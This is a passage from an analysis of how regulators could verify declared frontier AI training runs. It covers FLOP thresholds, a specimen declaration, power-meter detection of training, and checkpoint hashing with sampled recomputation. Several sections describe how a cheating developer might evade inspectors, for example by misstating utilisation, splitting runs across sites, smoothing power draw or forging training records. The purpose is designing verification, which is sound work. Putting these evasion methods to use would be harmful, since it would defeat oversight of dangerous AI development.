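The strictest proposal would require approval for some training runs, not just a declaration. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China stop work towards AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their agreement would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require the coalition's approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

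The 33-day run is a hundred times over the ban. Its cluster would pass 10²² FLOP in under five minutes and 10²⁴ in about eight hours, so at these limits notice after the start would come too late and approval has to come first. The agreement backs up the FLOP limits by barring anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s need about three weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and more than five and a half years to reach 10²⁴. The hardware limit therefore supports the FLOP limits well for a single group of chips, but a hundred such groups working on one model over the internet could in theory reach 10²⁴ in three weeks, although slow connections would lower their utilisation.

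Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider a limit set too high far worse than one set too low. The limits would have made it illegal to train DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two openly available models that took roughly 4 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They concede that the political will for such an agreement does not exist.

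### Is a FLOP threshold a good trigger?

The European Commission argues that counting FLOP is practical. Training compute is typically proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of training examples, so one figure captures both, and developers can estimate it fairly easily. The figure is especially useful for declaring a run because the developer knows it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

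The Commission also calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities, and its own examples show why. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if training took more than 10²³ FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A speech-transcription model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP meets both criteria, but the Commission excludes it because it performs only one task. It also excludes a weather model trained with the same amount of compute, though a rule based on FLOP alone would cover both.

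Misses are the more serious problem, and they become more common over time. Epoch AI estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given result threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023, when the American order set its threshold, needs about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, which is below the EU's threshold as well. The estimate is rough, and it describes the average result rather than any particular dangerous ability, but a fixed threshold clearly becomes outdated within a few years.

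Anthropic's June 2026 framework is meant to correct for both errors. According to The Decoder, it would cover developers that train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The government would review the criteria every year and eventually replace compute with measures of capability. The financial criterion exempts universities and small firms, but it is a mistake for detecting hidden runs, because a military programme may have no revenue and its research budget may be secret.

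I would keep the FLOP threshold as the trigger for a declaration and for little else. If it raises a false alarm, a lawful developer only has to fill in a form. That is tolerable, so the threshold can be set low enough to allow for several years of better algorithms. It is a poor reason to halt a run, because a false alarm would then do far more harm.

### Choices for the drafter

A declaration can be based on the compute a developer plans to use or the compute a run has reached. The developer can log reached compute, but only once the run is under way. Planned compute gives early notice but depends on the developer's word. A developer could declare 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, stay under a limit of 10²⁶, and decide in the last week to train the model a little more. The best answer is to use both. The developer declares a planned total and a maximum, and passing the maximum without a new declaration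 is a breach. The inspector then has to prove only that the run passed the maximum, which is much easier than proving what the developer originally intended.

Reinforcement learning uses chips both to generate attempts and to adjust the weights. Suppose pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 1.5 × 10²⁵, of which 80% goes on generating attempts. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but a rule that leaves out the attempts would count only 9.3 × 10²⁵, which puts the model below the limit. The drafter should count both steps, since the model learns from the attempts.

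California's definition counts the compute used in the original run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The EU rules also cover smaller models made from larger ones by distillation (training the small model on the large one's outputs) or quantisation (storing the weights less precisely). Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the compute of the original model counts towards the smaller version. Without that rule, a developer could train a large model in secret, distil it, and declare only the distillation, which takes much less compute.

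*Amendments.* A deadline in days has the same problem here as for the first notice. In the earlier example, the developer adds chips on day 10 and the run finishes on day 18. If the developer had two weeks to report the change, it could lawfully file on day 24, six days after the run ended. Developers should therefore have to file amendments before a change takes effect. To limit paperwork, the rule can require amendments only for changes that matter: a higher ceiling, more chips, another site, an earlier finish, or a further round of training on the same weights.

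### Correct and complete

Nuclear inspectors check whether a state's declaration is *correct*, meaning that what it declares is true, and *complete*, meaning that it leaves nothing out. A developer's declaration is incorrect if it reports 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning when the developer used 4 × 10²⁵. If the developer accurately describes its run in Texas but omits a second run in Ohio, the declaration is correct but incomplete.

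Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency mostly checked the material that states had declared. Iraq passed those checks while running an undeclared weapons programme, partly at the site the inspectors were visiting. The agency later obtained wider rights of access in the Additional Protocol of 1997. In North Korea, by contrast, checking a declaration led inspectors to suspect undeclared material. The country declared in 1992 that it had separated a small amount of plutonium on one occasion, but the agency's chemical analysis suggested it had done so several times.

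Correctness is easier to check than completeness, because the inspector knows where to look. Nobody can verify completeness from the declaration alone, but a good form makes omissions riskier. The Commerce proposal's quarterly statements of "nothing to report" would have done this, because a company hiding a run would have had to sign a false statement. Another method is to make the developer account for every chip at a site, including those it says are unrelated to the run. If a site holds 120,000 H100s and the declared run uses 100,000, the other 20,000 could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 33 days, twice the EU's threshold.

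### A specimen declaration

In the following declaration, an invented company, Example AI, reports the 33-day run and a short round of reinforcement learning afterwards. The company sends it to the regulator 30 days before the run starts.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer and signatory | Example AI and all its affiliates; signed by the chief executive |
| Purpose | General-purpose language model, intended for public release |
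| Starting point | New weights; no earlier model, no data generated by another model |
| Site and chips | One named site with 120,000 H100s, of which 100,000 work on this run |
| Number format and speed | 16-bit; 10¹⁵ FLOP per second per chip at peak |
| Expected utilisation | 35% |
| Pretraining | 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, days 0 to 33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP including generated attempts, on 50,000 H100s, days 40 to 50 |
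| Planned total and ceiling | 1.15 × 10²⁶ FLOP; ceiling 1.25 × 10²⁶ |
| Expected crossings | 10²⁵ FLOP on day 3.3; 10²⁶ on day 33 |
| Expected power | About 100 megawatts for pretraining |
| Checkpoints | One each night, all kept until the regulator releases them |
| Safety tests | At 2.5, 5 and 10 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and after reinforcement learning |
| Rest of the site | 20,000 H100s serving customers; no training job above 10²⁴ FLOP |
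| Other sites | No other run above 10²⁵ FLOP planned or under way |
| Amendments | Before any change to chips, sites, schedule or ceiling |

The regulator can check the arithmetic on the day the form arrives. The declared chips and utilisation give 10²⁶ FLOP in 33 days, and half the chips would take ten days to do the reinforcement learning. Consistent figures prove little, since a developer could make false figures add up, but they commit the developer to numbers that must stay consistent once the run begins.

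Utilisation is the entry a developer gains most by lying about. If the chips actually reach 50%, pretraining should end on day 23. If the cluster keeps working until day 33, it will have performed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the ceiling before reinforcement learning has started, and the dates on the form will still look right. Switching to 8-bit numbers could hide an even larger excess. The regulator therefore needs the developer's training logs, or some measurement of chip activity, as well as the schedule.

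The entries on the starting point, the rest of the site and the other sites are negative claims, and they concern whether the declaration is complete. An inspector can check the claim about the rest of the site by visiting the declared site. Checking the starting point depends on the developer's records, and checking the other sites depends on evidence from places that the declaration does not name.

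## Checking a declared run against electricity use

Example AI's declaration gives a site, a schedule and an expected level of power. Electricity use is an early outside check on all three, because every working chip draws power and a utility usually meters the site already. An inspector can use the shape of the site's power profile, the record of its draw over time, as evidence of what kind of work the chips are doing and when it began. The total energy puts rough limits on how much work they did. The shape is the better evidence, although nearly all tests of it have used single chips or simulations.

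### What a large run does to a site's power

At each step of a large run, every chip calculates adjustments to the weights from its own portion of the data, and then all the chips exchange results. None can begin the next step until the exchange is complete. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, includes power readings from a large training job on H100 servers. A chip draws close to its rated maximum power while it computes, but its draw can fall almost to the idle level during the exchange. Because all the chips do this together, the drops don't average out, and a site's draw can rise and fall by tens of megawatts. Each cycle takes from under a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job.

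An H100 has a rated maximum of 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses a drop in power of about 30% during each exchange, based on published measurements. With a drop of that size, the draw of Example AI's chips would swing by 21 megawatts about once a second for a month.

Slower events also change the power draw. The chips wait while the developer saves a checkpoint, so Example AI's nightly checkpoints should produce a dip each night. After a crash, the draw falls until the run restarts. One overheating chip or congested link can slow all the others, sometimes by tens of percent for seconds or hours, which changes the rhythm of the draw. According to Meta's 2024 report on training Llama 3, as cited by Kimpson and colleagues, temperature alone changed training speed by 1–2% over a day.

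Serving users produces a different, irregular pattern of power draw, because requests arrive at random and the software adds them to and removes them from the batch at every step. The draw rises in short bursts as chips read new prompts. Idle chips draw a low, nearly constant load. An idle A100 used between 63 and 96 watts, compared with about 370 when busy.

Reinforcement learning is harder to identify from its electricity use. Generating attempts is the same computation as serving a model, and updating the weights resembles pretraining, so the power profile is probably a mixture that depends on how the developer divides the chips between the two. None of the experiments below included reinforcement learning, which is a serious gap.

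| Work | Level of draw | Pattern over seconds | Pattern over hours and days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | High for weeks | Regular swings, often about once a second | Dips at checkpoints and failures |
| Serving users | Varies with demand | Irregular | Follows users' habits |
| Reinforcement learning | Uncertain | Probably irregular stretches between regular ones | Depends on how the developer divides the chips |
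| Idle | Low | Almost flat | Almost flat |

### Who takes the readings, and how often

An inspector can see the swings only if the readings come often enough. Choukse and colleagues report that utilities compare a customer's planned and actual use every 5 to 15 minutes. A 15-minute average covers about 900 one-second cycles, so it doesn't show the swings. It can still show the start and end of a run, a stoppage of an hour, and the total energy used. Utilities may also charge customers that depart from their plans, so a developer that expects to draw 140 megawatts from 2 January has a financial reason to warn its supplier. A regulator should compare that forecast, which was made for a different purpose, with the developer's declaration. Utility records leave out any power the site generates for itself.

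An inspector needs a dedicated meter to detect the rhythm in a training run's electricity use. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a meter suitable for existing sites would measure the supply to a rack or the whole site about ten times a second. In their simulations, the meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell from nearly 100% to 33%. Averaging over a full second reduced detection by a similar amount, because when a cycle lasts a second, every one-second average is the same.

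Chips also report their own power use, temperature and activity. These readings are easy to collect, but they pass through software that the operator controls, so the operator could supply false values or replay old ones.

Almost all the electricity that chips use leaves the building as heat, so an image of the cooling equipment can suggest whether a site is running. But each image captures one moment, and the next may come hours or days later. Power estimates from outside are also rough. Epoch gives its site figures a margin of a factor of 1.4, so a site estimated at 140 megawatts could be anywhere from 100 to 196. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods.

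| Source | Readings | Who controls it | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on one chip's supply cable | 200,000 to 10 million a second | Inspector, with access to the server | What kind of work that chip is doing |
| The chip's own counters | About one a second, up to tens | Site operator | The same, if the operator is honest |
| Meter on a rack or the site's supply | About ten a second | Inspector, if the meter is sealed | Whether a large synchronised run is under way, and since when |
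| Utility records | One every 5 to 15 minutes | Utility | Start, end, long stoppages, total energy |
| Satellite images | One every few hours or days | Satellite operator | Whether a site is running, and roughly how large it is |

### Recognising training

Researchers were classifying supercomputer jobs from technical readings, sometimes from power use alone, before anyone proposed using the method to monitor AI developers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) doubted that the results would carry over to frontier AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* judged that classifying jobs from power use would probably be difficult against a determined state, though feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. Experiments in 2026 got better results than these warnings suggested, but on narrower problems than an inspector would face.

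In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 openly available language models, each serving requests and undergoing three kinds of fine-tuning, and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A classifier first separated AI from other work and then training from serving. It was right 97% of the time on models that were not in its training data. The most informative feature was a brief drop in power at the end of each training step, when the chip writes the new weights and is limited by memory speed. Serving has no equivalent stage. The accuracy hardly changed when the researchers kept only one reading in 256, so an inspector could use much cheaper equipment. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), whose study Gargiulo and Kulp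 discuss, reached 98% using the chips' own counters.

Another method needs no examples of forbidden work. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), the inspector records the chip's supply current while it runs the declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among declared serving on one H200 GPU. The monitor caught all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

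The weak point is the reference recording. If the inspector forgets to record the idle chip, the monitor raises an alarm almost constantly while the chip is idle, so the mistake is obvious. If training is running while the inspector makes the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that it has done so. Inspectors therefore need to supervise the recording. Running some known training and checking that the alarm goes off would reveal some of these failures, but not all.

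At one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, monitors on all 100,000 of Example AI's chips would also give inspectors about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The rate comes from a single alarm, so it could easily be several times too high or too low, but either way an inspector would have to sample chips or look for alarms on many chips at once.

Both experiments used a single chip, which never has to wait for other chips, so its power use lacks the large swings of a real run. Kimpson and colleagues studied those swings, but with simulated data. They generated five-minute power profiles of a site where one large job took 90% of the AI power and eight small training jobs shared the rest. The large job was training in some profiles and serving in others. Their software uses a technique from sonar to track a rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. When set to raise a false alarm on 1% of the serving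 profiles, it detected at least 96% of the training profiles. The detection rate of a simpler test for a fixed rhythm fell from 98% to 59% once the rhythm drifted slightly. The training profiles are based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the serving model themselves and have not checked it against a real site.

A 1% false-alarm rate would be too high for continuous use. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a site that only served users would trigger about three alarms a day. The method therefore accumulates evidence over successive windows before raising an alarm. It produced three false alarms across 2,000 simulated days without a large training run. According to the method's formula, an undisguised run could still trigger the alarm in about ten minutes. The earlier timetable allowed two days to notice a suspicious run and a week to confirm it, and a fast meter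 could save nearly all of the two days but not the week.

All these groups also tested disguised training. They still caught most of it, with some large exceptions, and the disguises usually slowed the training or required extra computation.

An alarm at site level shows only that something with a regular cycle is running. Large batches of requests and the chips' own power controls can also have one. The inspector already expects an alarm at Example AI's site, so its timing matters most. A rhythm that appears five days before the declared start is evidence of a breach, and one that continues past day 33 needs explaining. The rhythm depends on the model size, the batch size and the layout of the chips, so a lasting jump midway through a run suggests a change that the developer should have reported. Even utility records would show the move from 100,000 to 300,000 chips in the earlier example,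 because the power draw would triple.

None of the experiments tested whether a declared training run can be distinguished from an undeclared one beside it. Their declared work was serving, or serving and idle time, which makes any training stand out. Detecting an undeclared run is harder at a site that may lawfully train models.

### Equipment that smooths the load

Grid operators have good reasons to want the swings gone. In January 2019 a faulty generating unit in Florida set off an oscillation that stopped only when operators disconnected the unit. The source driving that oscillation was about 200 megawatts, and Choukse and colleagues warn that the synchronised part of a large training job could be much bigger. Generators also need between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to Nvidia.

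Site operators can smooth the power draw by giving chips filler work in quiet moments, setting a minimum power level, or installing batteries in the racks. In a simulation by Choukse and colleagues, holding the chips at 90% of rated power or more used 10.5% more energy. Smoothing makes a run harder to check, because the rhythm fades and waiting chips draw almost as much power as busy ones. A smooth profile is not evidence of wrongdoing, since a lawful operator may need one to satisfy its utility. The declaration should list any smoothing equipment and its settings, and the inspector should put the meter between the batteries and the chips, where the rhythm is still present.

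### From energy to FLOP

To convert a meter reading into FLOP, an inspector needs to know how much power each chip accounts for and how fast it works. We assume that each H100 accounts for 1.4 kilowatts, twice the chip's own rating, including its share of the server, the network and the cooling. At that rate, 100,000 chips draw 140 megawatts and use about 113 gigawatt-hours (GWh) over 33.5 days, the declared 33 plus half a day for restarts. The earlier formula for a run's length also gives the computation done in that time, for any assumed utilisation.

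| Utilisation | FLOP for the same 113 GWh |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 35% (declared) | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
| 50% | 1.4 × 10²⁶ |

The table assumes that power does not change with utilisation. This is roughly right when chips lose time waiting for data from memory, but wrong when they stand idle for long periods. The last row is the over-ceiling case from the specimen declaration, and the inspector could not tell it from the declared case by energy alone. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable utilisation for a given job, and the corresponding power, as an unsolved problem.

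The electricity needed for a given amount of computation also depends on the chip. The whole Abilene site, drawing 824 megawatts, would use about 63 GWh for 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than half of what the H100s would use.

The power figure also depends on where it is measured. Example AI declared about 100 megawatts, or one kilowatt per chip, which might be a fair figure for the servers alone. A meter at the grid connection would show 140 megawatts, including cooling. If it isn't clear from the form which figure is meant, the inspector has to explain a gap of 40 megawatts. That could power another 28,000 H100s, enough for almost 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP during the run.

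Better information about the chips would narrow these gaps without closing them, because an operation has no fixed energy cost. For *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the researchers measured A100s and found a range from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, mostly because of the number format. Among 16-bit operations alone, the cost still doubled, from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. The site's energy is the sum of three parts:

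total energy = (declared operations × energy for each) + (undeclared operations × energy for each) + overhead

The inspector knows the total electricity use and, if the declaration is true, the number of declared operations. The inspector knows everything else only within a range. Undeclared work can therefore go undetected if its electricity use falls within the uncertainty about how much the declared work and the overhead used, and if there is enough free chip time to do it.

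An inspector who has only the power readings and a verified number format cannot rule out undeclared work equal to 41% of what the chip could do at full speed in the declared format, by the lower estimate. The upper estimate is 116%, which can exceed 100% because the hidden work could use the faster 8-bit format. The share falls to 5.9% if the inspector can also re-run the declared work on other chips, knows the original chips' clock speed, and can make several assumptions about the hidden work. No method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use.

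Example AI's 100,000 chips could perform 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed in 33.5 days. If the A100 results applied to them, the best case would allow 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work, which is above the EU's threshold, and the 41% figure would allow a second run larger than the declared one. This comparison is crude because the measurements come from single cards and the upper estimate assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator at once. Still, an energy total is far too imprecise to certify that a run stayed under a FLOP ceiling. It is better at exposing large discrepancies, such as extra chips or a run that continued for another week.

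### The unexplained remainder

An inspector can use the same arithmetic to look for signs of an undeclared run. They add up the energy that the declared work should have used and subtract it from the site's total. Suppose the utility's records for Example AI's site show 141 GWh over the 33.5 days.

| Item | Basis | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Site total | Utility records | 141 GWh |
| Declared pretraining | 100,000 chips at 1.4 kW | 113 GWh |
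| Declared serving | 20,000 chips at an average of 1.0 kW | 16 GWh |
| Unexplained | Subtraction | 12 GWh |

At 35% utilisation, the remaining 12 GWh is enough for about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU's threshold. But if customers kept the other 20,000 chips busier than expected, averaging 1.4 kilowatts each, that would account for 6.4 GWh. If a warm month also added 4% to the site's total through extra cooling, that would account for the other 5.6 GWh, and there would be no hidden run.

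Separate meters for the two groups of chips would show whether the extra energy went to the customers' part of the site. A site visit to count the chips would also help, because the extra energy cannot have gone to training unless there were chips free to do it. Power records cannot show which customers' jobs those chips were running.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stricter version, called compute accounting. The site keeps a register of what its chips do, inspectors verify the entries, and the site then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Inspectors might verify entries from power readings or by re-running samples of the work. The 120,000 chips provide about 95 million chip-hours in 33 days, and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation needs about 8 million, so the inspector has to account for about 92%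 of the hours to rule one out. This share rises with the size of the site. At Abilene it is 99%, because the same run would take only 1% of the site's capacity over that period.

### Other sites, and runs spread over several

The checks described so far work only if the inspector knows about the site. A hidden site that trained a model on 100,000 H100s would still have to draw 140 megawatts, and its utility would know. A national regulator could ask utilities to list customers that draw more than, say, 10 megawatts around the clock, and compare the list with the declared sites. A treaty inspector would need to get the records from another government, which might be the one hiding the run. For such cases, Baker and colleagues rely on intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and chip tracking.

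A run declared across two sites poses little difficulty, since the inspector can meter both and add up the energy. If the sites train in lockstep, the rhythm of their power use should also speed up and slow down at the same moments, which would be good evidence that they are training one model. This follows from how synchronised training works, but the experiments above did not test it.

Splitting an undeclared run across sites makes the evidence much weaker. The total energy stays about the same but is spread over many meters and perhaps several utilities. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives a site with 5,000 chips as an example of one that could contribute to a large joint run. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, such a site draws 7 megawatts, which is too little for satellites to detect reliably or for a utility to find unusual. Sites with slow connections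 between them may also exchange results less often, in which case their chips' power draw need not rise and fall together.

The same report predicts that lawful developers will keep training at a few large sites, while those who cheat will spread their training out once an agreement bans large runs. It concludes that inspectors may have to monitor quite small data centres, and that tracking chips through the supply chain is more promising than searching for secret buildings. It also proposes limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast internal links and an external link that is fast enough for answering users but too slow for training a model jointly with other groups. To enforce this limit, inspectors would need physical access to the site but not to the developer's code.

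## Checking that the reported checkpoints are genuine

Electricity records can show that Example AI's site trained something for 33 days, but not which model. In its declaration, Example AI promises a checkpoint every night, and the regulator will want to test some of these for dangerous abilities. Example AI could hand over checkpoints from a weaker model or from a decoy trained on more innocent data. The test results are of little use until the inspector knows that the files came from the declared run.

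### Filing a fingerprint now and showing the file later

A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 64 characters long for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that gives the same string, or to recover a file from its string.

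Example AI can send the regulator the hash of each checkpoint on the night it is saved and keep the file itself. Cryptographers call this a *commitment*. Suppose the regulator asks on day 45 to see the checkpoint from night 30. Example AI loads it on a computer with no network connection, in a place both sides have agreed on, and the regulator's program hashes it. If the result matches the hash sent on night 30, the file has not changed since. The agreement should also state who may be present, which tests they may run and what they may take away. A missing file should count as a failed check, because otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by deleting it.

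A matching hash does not show where the file came from. Example AI could train a separate, weak model and file its hashes every night, and every later comparison would succeed. To link the checkpoints to the run, the company also has to file hashes of its training code, settings and data. An inspector could work out a short entry, such as a learning rate, by hashing likely values and comparing the results. To prevent this, the company adds a long random number to the entry before hashing it and reveals both later.

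For large files, developers can use a *Merkle tree*. They cut the file into pieces, hash each piece, and hash the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains, and they report only that. A checkpoint with 405 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 810 gigabytes. If the developer cuts it into a million pieces, they can prove that any one piece belongs to it by giving the inspector that piece and about 20 hashes, without showing the rest. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applied the idea to training. The developer builds a hash tree over the data, and an inspector later chooses which batches to check.

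### Shavit's method, step by step

Shavit's scheme starts with each chip's *firmware*, the low-level software that the chip's maker supplies and signs. The firmware would briefly freeze the chip at random moments, copy the shard of weights in its memory to the developer's storage, and hash the copy. It would then write the hash to a part of the chip that only the firmware can change, or send it to a server the inspector trusts. The timing has to be random because a developer that knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. Nvidia has already used firmware in a similar way, to limit cryptocurrency mining on some graphics cards.

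During training, the developer keeps a record of the code and settings, the random numbers used, the data in the order it was used, and regular checkpoints. The checkpoints have to include the optimiser's state (the running averages the training software uses to calculate the next adjustment), because nobody can resume a run accurately without it.

The inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners and examines them on site or at a neutral location. For every hash on a chip, the developer must produce the matching shard and the record of the training that led to it. The inspector then recomputes parts of the record and compares the results.

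| Step | What success proves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The chip logs a hash | This chip held these exact weights | Firmware that can interrupt the chip and read its memory; a chip that refuses unsigned or outdated firmware |
| The inspector examines the chip | The developer still has it, and its log is intact | A register of chips; packaging that shows tampering |
| The developer produces the shard and record | The developer has the weights behind the hash | Storage for checkpoints and data |
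| The inspector recomputes segments | The declared data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next | Chips of the same type, which both sides trust |
| The inspector checks the record against the rule | The run stayed within its limits on compute, data or test scores | The same trusted chips |

The visits are necessary because an owner with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its electronic protections, though this usually leaves damage that an inspector could find. Few visits are needed if a hidden run uses many chips. Suppose Example AI secretly trained a model on the 20,000 H100s it had declared for serving customers. At Shavit's rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days on average, 96% of those chips would hold at least one hash from the run after 33 days. An inspector who examined 14 chips, drawn at random from all 120,000, would have a 91% chance of finding at least one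 of these hashes.

A hash from before a run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there, so Shavit promises to catch only runs that go on to at least twice the limit. The firmware also can't tell training from climate modelling. Until it can, some chips have to be exempt, and the guarantee doesn't cover them. Chips already in use may have none of the security features.

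The developer can also forge the record. It could claim that a logged shard was just the random numbers that training starts from, or present one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. To counter this, Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that a public random-number generator produces from a short seed, so that the inspector can regenerate them. The developer would also commit to its settings and data before the run, when it cannot yet know which weights the chips will log.

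These checks do not make forgery impossible. The recomputation step comes from *proof of learning*, a technique that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 to let a company prove it had trained a model itself. Other researchers soon found ways to fool the original version. The problem Shavit addresses is harder, because the forger has the true record to work from and may be willing to use more computation to produce the fake than the training run itself used. He suggests that inspectors keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do.

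Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a test of whether a model trained on the declared data. Shortly after training on a passage, a model predicts that passage unusually well, and the effect then fades. If the record lists a harmless passage just before a checkpoint but the model really trained on something else, the checkpoint will show no such improvement. The inspector only has to run the model on the passage, which takes much less computation than repeating the training. The paper's tests caught a wide variety of forgeries, including every attack then known from research on proof of learning. A temporary improvement shows that the model saw the declared text, but the model may also have trained on undeclared text.

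### How much to recompute

Repeating a whole run would cost as much as the run, so the inspector recomputes a random sample. If 1% of segments are false, one random segment is genuine with probability 0.99, and 300 of them are all genuine with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The inspector therefore finds at least one false segment 95% of the time. For a false share *q* and *n* recomputed segments:

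probability of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of catching at least one false segment, *n* is about 3 ÷ q, so the number of segments to check grows tenfold each time the false share shrinks tenfold. The last column below assumes that Example AI's run takes one step a second and that each segment is 100 steps long, which gives 28,512 segments.

| False share of segments | Sample for a 95% chance | Sample for a 99% chance | Share of the run recomputed for 95% |
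|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 0.1% |
| 5% | 59 | 90 | 0.2% |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 10.5% |

(The formula slightly overstates the last row, because an inspector would not draw the same segment twice.)

A developer could train a forbidden model elsewhere and insert it halfway through the declared record, as though ordinary training had led to it. Only one segment would be false, and an inspector who checked 300 random segments out of 28,512 would have about a 1% chance of picking it. Inspectors should therefore also look for unusually large distances between successive checkpoints. Shavit expects that developers may have to disclose these distances, and a switch from one model to another would produce one far larger than the rest. A developer could spread the change over many segments, but random sampling would then be more likely to find a false one.

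Recomputing 300 segments takes over eight hours on the full 100,000 H100s. An inspector with 1,000 H100s would need 35 days, longer than the run itself, and one with 10,000 would need three and a half days. Segments of ten steps would cut these times to a tenth, because the number of segments in the sample depends on the share that are false, not on their length, but they would require ten times as many checkpoints. The nightly checkpoints in Example AI's declaration are far too sparse for this kind of check, since recomputing even one segment between them would take the whole cluster a full day.

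Keeping a checkpoint every 100 steps for the entire run would take about 23,000 terabytes of storage for a model of 405 billion weights, not counting the optimiser's state. *SciCheck* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. At the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the developer files a single Merkle root for that epoch's checkpoints. A number that nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of the next block on a public blockchain, then determines which segments will be checked. The developer keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest.

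A regulator could apply the same procedure daily to a large pretraining run. Example AI would hold about 700 terabytes at a time, and the regulator would check nine segments a day, using roughly 1,000 H100s. If a tenth of the segments were false, the regulator would have a better than 95% chance of finding out within four days. If 1% were false, reaching that level of confidence would take the whole run. Daily checks therefore give early warning only of crude forgery. The regulator would also need to have the chips ready before the run starts.

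### Arithmetic that does not repeat exactly

Two genuine runs of the same training segment usually end with slightly different weights, because chips round their results and the order of addition therefore matters. With three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Thousands of parallel calculations finish in a different order each time, and the resulting differences compound over the training steps. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that a mismatch between the hashes of two training runs proves nothing.

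An inspector can allow for this with a tolerance. *SciCheck* measures the distance between the recomputed and committed weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026), which is about chains of AI tasks rather than training, requires both the distance measure and the limit to be public when the developer makes its commitment, so that neither side can adjust them after seeing a result. A developer could still exploit the tolerance by pushing every segment in a chosen direction by just less than the limit, because each check starts afresh from a committed checkpoint.

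The alternative is to make the arithmetic repeat exactly by fixing the order of every addition. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, tested this on a model of 7 billion weights using eight H100s. Training slowed by 1.6% with passages of 2,048 text fragments and by 8.2% with passages of 8,192. Larger models also split individual calculations across the chips in a server, which then have to exchange results. Existing methods for making that exchange repeatable reduce its speed by 64% to 89%. The researchers think software written for the purpose could recover most of the loss, but they have not built it.

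Even then, chips sometimes produce a wrong result without reporting an error. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of about one such event per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours. Example AI's run uses 79 million chip-hours, so it would contain about 800 to 8,000 events, affecting roughly 3% to 24% of its segments. An inspector who demanded an exact match on 300 segments might see 8 to 73 failures in an honest run. Allowing small differences would eliminate many of these failures, since one wrong digit often has little effect, but some would remain.

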